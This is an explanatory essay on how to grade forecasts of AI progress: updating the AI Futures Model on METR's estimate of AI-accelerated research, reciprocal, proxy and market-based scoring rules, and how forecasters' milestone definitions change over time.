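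In August, even the most aggressive model-based forecast from Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 in November below 4%. They used the surprising result to update the model itself.

The AI Futures Model has many uncertain settings, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions. Each combination of settings produces one trajectory. Lifland and colleagues left their probabilities for the settings unchanged, discarded the trajectories that didn't match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, and used the rest to calculate new dates.

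A simplified example with 1,000 invented trajectories shows how much such a filter can do:

| Type of trajectory | Number before filtering | Share matching the estimate | Number left | Share with automated research in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 60% | 30 | 90% |
| Medium | 350 | 2% | 7 | 20% |
| Slow | 600 | 0% | 0 | 2% |

Before filtering, 127 of the 1,000 trajectories, or 13%, have automated research in 2027. After filtering, 37 trajectories remain. If the last column still holds for them, 77% of them, or about 28, have automated research in 2027. Filtering is another use of Bayes' rule, with a likelihood of 1 for each trajectory that matches and 0 for each that doesn't.

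In the real model, the filter gave a median of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because an excess over 1 that grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months doubles about every 3.3 months, more slowly than in most of the trajectories that matched only the November figure.

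Filtering has two weaknesses here. The new forecast depends on a small set of trajectories that the model had considered very unlikely, and nobody had much reason to check that part of the model carefully. A result this surprising may also mean that the model's equations are wrong, which no choice of settings would fix. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also used simpler methods:

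| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, November figure only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the rising research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

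The authors based their forecast of 2027 on these results, above all the METR report. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and some of that data is its employees' opinions of its own models.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

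The public can't check most of the evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. The removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR seems fairly trustworthy, since it took no payment from Anthropic and said openly what it couldn't show, but readers still have to rely on its judgment about whether AI caused most of the acceleration, which is the most important step.

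The visible evidence depends on the method used. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are arguably the better guide.

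The next table shows how the acceleration due to AI depends on both uncertain numbers. METR guessed that AI's share was 80%, and 50% is the lowest value consistent with METR calling it a majority.

| Overall pace compared with the past | Acceleration due to AI at an 80% share | At a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The first two rows are close to what some people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

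A one-off jump could also look like a change of speed. Anthropic's Mythos models were much better than their predecessors, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step up followed by the old rate of progress. METR's data on unreleased models makes that account hard to maintain, but a jump combined with faster progress is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the figure to 1.69. The user warned that the error bars were large enough for the whole pattern to be noise, and that hiring might explain part of it, but still thought progress was probably running at about twice the earlier rate. On this account, the multiple was around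 1.5 for much of 2026.

The measure also covers mainly tasks with clear answers. Research includes deciding which problems are worth working on, and an AI could improve quickly at tasks with clear answers while remaining mediocre at choosing problems. This limitation matters more for the claim that AI will soon replace researchers than for the claim that it is speeding up research now.

Filtering on 1.7 as if it were exact leaves out these doubts. To include them, suppose a study like METR's would produce an estimate this high 70% of the time if the true acceleration due to AI were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7/0.15, or 4.7, which raises the probability that the true figure is at least 1.7 to only 16% for someone who fully believed August's 4%. The result justifies a larger change for anyone who already had reason to doubt the August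 model. There were such reasons by November, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September.

Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings weren't surprising and led to only minor updates, because the major ones had come earlier. That may well be true, but a grader can't give full credit for it without a probability from before the report. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, had already published a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong.

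### A threshold written in advance

Anthropic had written its own version of this indicator into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The July 2026 policy describes "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling, plausibly caused by AI, of the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In early November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

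The disagreement is understandable, because a threshold of 2 falls in the middle of a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on the baseline, which for METR was the period up to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably by then, the speedup relative to the rate before AI helped is larger than METR's figure. A forecast that uses such a threshold should specify the baseline period, who makes the measurement, and whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval has to pass it.

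### One indicator, two claims

The same evidence can have a high likelihood ratio for one part of a story and a low one for another. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might take off, treats METR's estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI turned out to be better at research and improving faster than he had thought. He treats the same estimate as only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI research is automated until it reaches superintelligence.

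The explosion depends on a loop with three links: better AI has to provide more research labor, more labor has to produce more effective research, and more research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than expected. On the second link, a speedup of about 2 has already happened, which rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speedup. Such a shortage could still begin later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The third link looks only slightly stronger than expected. If AI didn't cause the recent acceleration, progress came more easily than expected for some other reason, so someone who doubts AI's role should update less on the first link and more on the third.

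The scenario in *AI 2027* requires both automated research and an intelligence explosion. A grader who moved the whole scenario forward by five months would treat evidence about automated research as equally good evidence about an intelligence explosion.

### What would separate the remaining views

People who accept that progress has doubled can still disagree about whether it will keep accelerating, and past data won't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve, including straight lines with a break and exponentials. It found that progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But several curves fitted the data, so the rate of growth remained uncertain.

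A better indicator would be one for which the two views imply different values in 2027. On METR's graph, Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year. If that rate stays constant, the index will gain 14.5 points in the next six months. If the rate doubles smoothly over a year, it will gain about 17.3. The 2.8-point difference is small, since early and later versions of the same Anthropic model can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. After a full year the gains would be 29 and about 42 points, which should be different enough to distinguish the two views, but that would be in November 2027, less than two months before the headline deadline.

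## Scoring against other forecasters when no outcome exists yet

Even a good early indicator can take months to produce a result. A grader who wants a score sooner can replace the missing outcome with other people's judgment. Some ways of doing this give forecasters a better reason to be honest than others.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong track records into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and their prize shrinks with the squared distance between their prediction and that median. Suppose one team's median probability for automated AI research by the end of 2027 is 40%. A member of the other team who predicted 50% gets a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, which can be calculated before 2027 ends.

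Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's answers works only if trying to do so leads them to the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Once they settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by switching alone. The answers that took less work stop being stable if the others know that at least one forecaster will always do the serious modeling, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

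Honesty also depends on what forecasters expect of the other team. If they give weight a to being right and weight b to the prize, their best announcement is

(a × own belief + b × expected median of the other team) / (a + b)

A forecaster who believes 60%, expects the other team to say 30%, and cares three times as much about the prize should announce about 38%. The formula gives their own belief only if they expect the other team to hold the same belief on average.

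Private evidence breaks this condition. Suppose everyone starts at 20%, and each forecaster then sees one piece of evidence that is favorable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Favorable evidence raises the probability to 50%, and unfavorable evidence lowers it to 6%. A forecaster who is now at 50% thinks a member of the other team is equally likely to have seen either kind, so they expect that person's forecast to be 28% on average. They therefore expect a better score from announcing 28% than from announcing 50%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

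In a June 2021 test of the idea, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for $100 prizes by predicting what would happen, and a second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the money only by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. The superforecasters did best, at −0.87. On a second measure, which covered each forecaster's full range of percentiles, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

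This is good evidence that people try about as hard to predict a panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes, at least over four weeks. But the panel was competing to predict real outcomes, so the experiment didn't show what happens when two teams have only each other's forecasts to predict.

An earlier study, from August 2020, did use two such teams, each with about a dozen skilled forecasters. They estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with no change of policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' overall median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports differed from their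 beliefs by about 15% on average.

### Proxy scoring rules

Under a proxy scoring rule, people forecast the event itself, and the grader compares their forecasts with an estimate of its probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, use the Brier formula with an estimate m in place of the outcome, which gives a penalty of (p − m)². The forecaster doesn't know m in advance, so the expected penalty is

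E[(p − m)²] = (p − E[m])² + Var(m)

If p is the announced probability and m is the estimate it is scored against, the expected value of (p − m)² is smallest when p equals the average value the forecaster expects m to take. Reporting an honest belief therefore gives the best expected score only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, though it can be wrong in any particular case. If the true probability is 40%, for example, an estimate that is equally likely to be 20% or 60% is unbiased. The real outcome is also unbiased, since it equals 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the ordinary Brier score is a special case. But a forecaster who believes 40% and expects the estimate to average 25% gets the best expected score by announcing 25%.

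An unbiased estimate can be better than the outcome for comparing two forecasters. The difference between their penalties is (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2m), where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts and m is the value they are scored against. Because m isn't squared, replacing the outcome with an unbiased estimate doesn't change the expected difference. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves a more general version of this result and shows that the comparison becomes less noisy if the estimate varies less than the outcome.

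Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on 98 geopolitical questions from 2013–14. As a proxy for each outcome, they used the forecasters' average, pushed away from 50% (70% became 84%, for example) because people who hold different pieces of evidence are collectively entitled to more confidence than any one of them. They then tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs. With 30 questions, scoring against real outcomes identified the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time, and scoring against the proxy did so 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy was slightly ahead, presumably because a few real outcomes involve a lot of luck. These results are impressive for a method that uses no outcomes, but the questions all closed within a year and the crowd was fairly accurate.

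### Self-resolving prediction markets

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use the last forecast in a market as the estimate. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, combines them with any private evidence, and announces a probability once. After every announcement there is a small, fixed chance that the market ends, so nobody knows who will be last.

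When it ends, the final forecast r takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the market's probability from q₀ to q₁ receives

r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]

A forecaster who raised the probability from 20% to 50% gains 0.36 if the final forecast is 60%, and loses 0.19 if it is back at 20%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too few people follow them to check their work.

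Letting later forecasters see earlier reports solves the problem of private evidence. In the example above, a forecaster at 50% had a reason to announce 28% because the other team wouldn't know about the favorable evidence. If a later forecaster sees an honest report of 50% and adds one independent piece of evidence, their forecast is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, so it averages 50%.

This may instead tempt people to exaggerate to push the final forecaster toward certainty, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence from later forecasters removes this incentive. In the example, where evidence can only be favorable or unfavorable, their formula requires six later forecasters. If evidence came in grades about a tenth as far apart, small exaggerations would be more tempting and the number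 required would rise to 26. If that evidence also pointed the right way only 60% of the time, the number would be about 230.

According to the theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that anyone who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. The theorem assumes that forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk, and start with the same probabilities. Everyone must have some useful evidence, but nobody's can be overwhelming, and different evidence must lead to different forecasts. Finally, given the outcome, one person's evidence must not help predict another's. Other equilibria exist. For example, everyone could repeat the opening forecast, although nobody would then earn anything for improving it.

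These assumptions fit AI timelines badly. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how AI progress works, so they don't share starting probabilities. Most forecasters also read the same METR reports and benchmark scores, so 230 of them would provide far fewer than 230 independent pieces of evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues gave proofs but no experiments, and called for tests of the design in practice.

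### Grading by the current probability

The simplest method compares an old forecast with today's probability from a prediction market or forecasting community. This is a proxy score with the current probability as m.

Suppose a bold forecaster gave 60% to automated AI research by the end of 2027 and a cautious one gave 15%. Neither changes the forecast, but the market moves as news arrives:

| Date of grading | Market probability | Bold forecaster's penalty | Cautious forecaster's penalty |
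|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| November 2026 | 65% | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| June 2027 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| End of 2027, if it hasn't happened | – | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| End of 2027, if it has happened | – | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The lead changes twice before there is any outcome. At each review, the forecaster closer to the market is ahead, so the ranking depends only on whether the market is above or below 37.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. November's grades alone make the bold forecaster look nearly perfect, but a market at 65% implies a 35% chance that the event won't happen, in which case the cautious forecaster will win.

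The market may have been reasonable in November, since good forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes. But the reversal shows that a score depends on the date of the market probability, so a grader should publish both the probability and its date with every score, and preferably a series of scores instead of one. A probability from well after the forecast is a better test than one from the same day, because it reflects news that the forecaster had to anticipate.

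A widely read scenario such as *AI 2027* can also improve its own score by persuading the people who set the community probability, even though nothing has happened to confirm its predictions.

### The objection from conformity

All these methods reward agreement, so a forecaster who is right when most others are wrong scores badly until the outcome is known. This is a problem for scoring AI forecasts, because most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

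The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters underestimated it most. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025.

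A forecaster who had given AI a 40% chance of winning gold would have received a penalty of 0.14 when scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%, while anyone who copied the superforecasters would have received zero. Once AI had won gold, the Brier scores would have been 0.36 for the lone forecaster and 0.95 for the copier, so the earlier scores would have ranked them in the wrong order for about three years.

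The damage is worse when the score also determines a prize. A forecaster who believed 40% but expected the panel to say about 2% would have had a reason to report 2%, and nobody would have seen the better forecast. Pushing the average away from 50%, as Witkowski and colleagues do, can add to a shared error. It turns an average of 20% into 6%, which increases the error if 20% was already too low.

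However, most people who disagree sharply with a skilled crowd are wrong. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups, and even individuals, chosen because their views were close to other forecasters' could later be about as accurate as much larger crowds. Agreement is therefore useful evidence of skill where crowds are usually right. It was poor evidence for AI benchmarks after 2022, because most forecasters erred in the same direction.

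Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who designed reciprocal scoring, accept much of this objection. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they call scores based on other people's judgment a "silver standard" and write that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". They would trust such scores only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help predict measurable outcomes. They also propose asking every long-run question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecast. The first answer records what the lone forecaster believes, and once the outcome is known, a grader can check whether the early scores ranked people correctly. Karger and his colleagues expected reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as time horizons lengthened, but they had no data on this.

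If a panel has a consistent bias, a grader could try to correct for it. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes "surrogate" scoring rules, which build a noisy substitute for the outcome from people's forecasts, estimate how often it is wrong, and adjust the scores for that error rate. But the errors in AI forecasts may change over time. Cotra's errors, for example, changed direction between 2025 and early 2026, so a correction based on the first year would have made the second year's forecasts worse.

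## Changes in what a milestone means

A score is fair only if the milestone means the same thing at grading as it did in the original forecast. Forecasters often redefine their milestones, sometimes for good reasons, so a grader has to work out how each change affects the original claim.

Clarifying a milestone settles cases that the old wording left open, without changing the verdict in clear cases. For example, someone who predicted that AI would do all of a company's coding might add that testing the code counts as coding. Replacing a milestone means forecasting a different event, perhaps because it is easier to measure. This is harmless if the new event gets its own date and the old forecast is still scored. Loosening or tightening a milestone changes which outcomes count as success for the same claim. If someone does this after seeing evidence, the score partly reflects the edit.

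The same condition can clarify one forecast and loosen another. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* stated that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. That clarifies the group's forecasts from August onward. It changes nothing for *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which had already assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow AI down. Between the two publications, the group's supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Applying the new condition to forecasts from that period loosens them, because a slowdown would then excuse a miss.

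### How experts explain failed predictions

The best evidence on how forecasters treat their own misses comes from politics. Tetlock's long project followed 284 experts, and he questioned many of them again once the outcomes were clear. Those who had been wrong rarely said so plainly. He lists seven defenses, including that an outside shock had intervened, that politics is too unpredictable to judge anyone by, and that the expert had made the right mistake by erring on the safer side. These three come up most easily with AI timelines:

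| Defense | How it might sound for AI | What a grader can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction was almost right | "AI did nearly all the coding" | The share it did, and the share the forecast required |
| Only the timing was off | "It will happen in 2029 instead" | A new date with a probability, scored as a new forecast |
| The conditions were not met | "Companies slowed down" | Proof that the slowdown was large enough under a rule set beforehand |

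Any of these defenses can be true. The pace multiplier is a version of the timing defense, but it gives new dates that can also turn out wrong.

To see whether experts learned from their misses, Tetlock asked them in advance how likely their own view of a situation was to be right, and how likely an outcome was under that view and under a rival one. Bayes' rule then gives how much they should change their minds. For example, an expert might be 70% sure of a view under which an event has a 20% chance, while the event has a 60% chance under the rival view. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 44%.

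Tetlock found that surprised experts adjusted their estimates too little. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the prescribed amount. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, moved only 19%, and in some exercises moved in the wrong direction. In the example, a typical fox would end up at about 55% and a typical hedgehog at 65%.

Tetlock says in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that in the 1980s, American conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, while liberals worried that President Reagan was driving it back toward Stalinism. Neither group foresaw reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet nearly everyone felt that they had been right. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform. People could sincerely believe they had been right because their original predictions were loose enough to fit almost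 any outcome.

### What hindsight does to memory

Forecasters also misremember what they predicted. Many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* describes experts who estimated in 1988 the chance that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. When Tetlock asked them in 1992–93 to recall their estimates, their answers were on average 31 percentage points too high. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%, which would reduce the Brier penalty from 0.64 to 0.09.

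Hindsight can presumably distort a forecaster's memory of a definition too. Someone who vaguely predicted "AI that can do research" may later remember picturing the kind of system that appeared. Cotra recalls that her forecast about publishable papers was mostly about the mathematics, but only a note from January could confirm this.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project has changed its main milestone twice since publishing *AI 2027*. The definitions come from Lifland and Jurkovic, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and Lifland and colleagues.

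| Main milestone | Adopted | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated coder | December 2025 | With 5% of the computing power, AI alone would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI |
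| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI |

The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder because AI no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate for meeting the cost and speed requirement was about seven months at the 2024 rate of progress. Jurkovic estimated six months, and forecasters from FutureSearch nearly 14. The group's December model, with Lifland's settings, put the automated coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder around the end of 2031, so the definition alone can move the date by about a year.

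A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. Under the December definition, it must be able to automate the company's coding and match the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments (research taste). It doesn't have to meet the old requirement of 30 times the speed and number, so a company could in principle have a superhuman AI researcher without a superhuman coder.

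The meaning of "superhuman AI researcher" has also changed. In April 2025 it meant an AI that could match the company's best researchers if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since December 2025 it has meant an AI that only needs to match the researchers themselves.

Here is what this implies for comparing dates:

| Dates to compare | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder in January 2027 (one version of the April 2025 model) and in December 2031 (December 2025 model) | Yes. The group ran the old milestone through the new model |
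| Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, late 2029 (December 2025) and mid-2028 (April 2026) | Yes |
| Lifland's medians of 2030 for a superhuman coder (April 2025) and mid-2032 for an automated coder (December 2025) | Partly. The later milestone is easier, so his timelines had lengthened by more than the dates suggest |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder in mid-2028 (April 2026) and the group's superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (November 2026) | Partly. The later milestone is harder, so timelines had shortened by more than the dates suggest |
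| Superhuman AI researcher as forecast in April 2025 and in November 2026 | No. The definition became easier |

Older records mix milestones even more. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, by which it now means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The apparent fall in his median from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 compares two different milestones. The 2050 figure is a rough inference from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 figure is his median for a "point of no return". The November 2023 figure is for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Readers can see these differences in the original statements, most of which the group quotes, but not in the graph. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, from the development of a particular system to human extinction.

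### Cotra's parity threshold

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year AI would be good enough for a leading company to fire all its human researchers and slow down by no more than 25%. By August she was using a different milestone, "parity", which Planned Obsolescence defines in a footnote as the point when the leading company would be better off firing its human technical staff than giving up its AI agents.

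If the company's current speed is 1, the January milestone requires AI working alone to reach at least 0.75. If AI currently makes the company U times as fast, the humans would work at a speed of 1/U without it, so parity requires AI alone to exceed 1/U. The two thresholds are equal when U is 1.33, and parity is the harder milestone when U is lower.

Lifland and colleagues used an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. At 1.2, AI working alone has to reach 83% of the current speed for parity, so parity is harder than the January milestone. At 1.7, it has to reach only 59%, so parity is easier. The order of difficulty reversed within six months, although nobody changed either definition.

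Cotra disclosed the difference. She thinks the two milestones will arrive at similar times and that her forecasts are too noisy for the difference to matter, which is reasonable for a rough forecast. A grader should still score the 10% against the January milestone, because that is the milestone she gave it for.

### Measures that disappear

Sometimes the body that defines a measure withdraws it. The survey analyzed by Epoch AI included a question about OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, which rated several kinds of risk from low to critical. The median forecast was a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise from medium to high during 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through other policies, and the question ended without an answer.

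Voiding the persuasion question changes the median forecaster's score modestly. The other three questions about OpenAI's ratings resolved yes, and the median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% give an average Brier score of 0.26. If the persuasion rating had stayed at medium, the average over all four would have been 0.23, and if it had risen to high, 0.28. Voiding the question was the right choice, because anyone who guessed the missing rating would have been scoring the forecasts against their own opinion.

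A company that controls a measure could also drop it to avoid an embarrassing result. Graders can avoid having to judge why the company dropped the measure by naming a second source when they write the question, such as an outside test of the same ability, and specifying when to use it.

Fast progress can also make a measure unavailable. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring coding time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are far more expensive to build and to test on humans. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If measures are more likely to fail when AI improves quickly, voiding the affected questions will remove more fast outcomes than slow ones, and the remaining questions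 will make progress look slower than it was.

### When critics move the milestone

Critics can make a forecast look wrong by presenting it as more confident than it was. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected that articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied the group was confident an AI milestone would arrive in 2027. The group had said only that 2027 was the most likely year, so if the milestone didn't arrive then, that would count against the forecast much less than the articles suggested.

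It is easy to make the automated coder milestone stricter by accident. Under its informal definition, the milestone is met if the leading company would sooner give up its software engineers than its coding AI, even if no one loses a job. A critic who marks the forecast wrong because the company still employs engineers has added a requirement. However, the same wording lets a supporter declare success too early, since no company is likely to test the choice by giving up either one.

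Redwood Research treated Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 more fairly. Before the deadline, it wrote a more precise definition of powerful AI, so that the prediction could be proved right or wrong, and gave a 6% probability that the prediction would come true under that definition. A skeptic has some incentive to choose a demanding definition, so it would have been even better if Anthropic had agreed to the wording.

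### A test for legitimate changes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos studied a similar problem with scientific theories. Scientists can protect almost any theory from a failed prediction by changing one of its supporting assumptions, and sometimes they are right to do so. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of it. Lakatos called such a change "progressive" if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and "degenerating" if it only explains away the failure.

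Graders can adapt this into a test with two conditions:

1. The new version must forbid something that the old one allowed. A claim forbids an outcome if that outcome would make it false.
2. The forecaster must state the new version before the evidence that would help it.

Graders have to decide now which version to score, so they can't apply Lakatos's requirement that the new predictions come true. A forecast that gives probabilities rarely rules anything out, so the new version should instead give a lower probability to some outcome that could still happen. Lowering the probability that the milestone is reached in 2027 doesn't count if 2027 has already ended.

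**The automated coder.** Suppose someone replaces "superhuman coder" with "automated coder" in the scenario's prediction for March 2027. An AI that does all the coding, but without the speed and numbers required of a superhuman coder, would then count as a hit instead of a miss. Because the new milestone is easier, any outcome that makes the new claim false would also have made the old one false. The substitution therefore rules out no additional outcomes and fails the test.

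The AI Futures Project gave the automated coder its own, later dates instead of making that substitution. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028, which implied at least a 50% chance of the easier automated coder by the end of 2028. In December, his median for an automated coder was late 2029, so he gave it less than a 50% chance by the end of 2028. An early arrival would count more heavily against the new forecast than the old one, which satisfies the first condition. He also published the new forecast before the rapid progress of 2026, and that progress mostly counted against it. The December forecast therefore qualifies as a new forecast, and the prediction for March 2027 keeps its original milestone.

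**Kokotajlo's time horizon threshold.** In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo kept the definition of an automated coder but, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the coding time horizon it would need at 80% reliability from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At his estimate of four months per doubling, the change brings the date forward by about six months, or less if the doublings speed up, as his model assumes.

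This change passes the first condition, even though it looks like loosening a threshold after seeing evidence. Under the old estimate, an AI with a one-year horizon could fall well short of automating a company's coding, and that result would now count against him. The change also passes the second condition, as long as nobody counts Opus 4.6 as support for the new threshold. No AI had come close to a one-year horizon by then, so the evidence that could test his estimate was still to come.

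### Safeguards

Graders should save a copy of the forecast, including its footnotes and supplements, when they start, and not rely on the author to keep one. The copy protects against silent edits and faulty memories, and it can be necessary even when an edit is announced. When the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume no slowdown, it edited its supplementary materials to match and announced the edit, but anyone who wants to know exactly what the materials implied before August needs an older copy.

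A dated change log lets readers see what changed without comparing copies. A useful entry gives the old value, the new value and the reason. After Lifland updated his two models in May 2025, the summary table in his forecast with Jurkovic showed the April medians of 2027 and 2028 next to the new ones, 2029 and 2030. The group's dated correction to its December 2025 post is less helpful. The group wrote that the new model's superhuman coder dates had moved back "slightly", but replaced the old graph with the new one.

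Forecasters can also state in advance what would change their minds, which stops them from deciding afterward which way the evidence points. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, that would be evidence for shorter timelines, and if it no more than doubled, that would be evidence for longer ones. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had more than tripled their combined revenue. Kokotajlo had committed to the direction of his update but not its size. Graders can make a similar commitment by listing, next to each verdict, the evidence that would reverse it.

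Graders who didn't write the forecast have less reason to excuse its misses. Armstrong's volunteers, for example, gave Kurzweil's predictions a much lower grade than he gave them himself. Authors can be strict too. In the August update, the AI Futures Project noted that leading companies' security might look better if it considered only the protection of model weights, but still thought they hadn't reached the level in its scenario. It also said that its forecast of public attention to AI was its biggest error, then wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure than a survey that showed no increase. A better measure would be useful for the next forecast, but the miss should still count. Outside graders may be biased too, especially if they have publicly attacked the forecast, so it helps if a supporter and a critic agree on the definitions before either sees the results.

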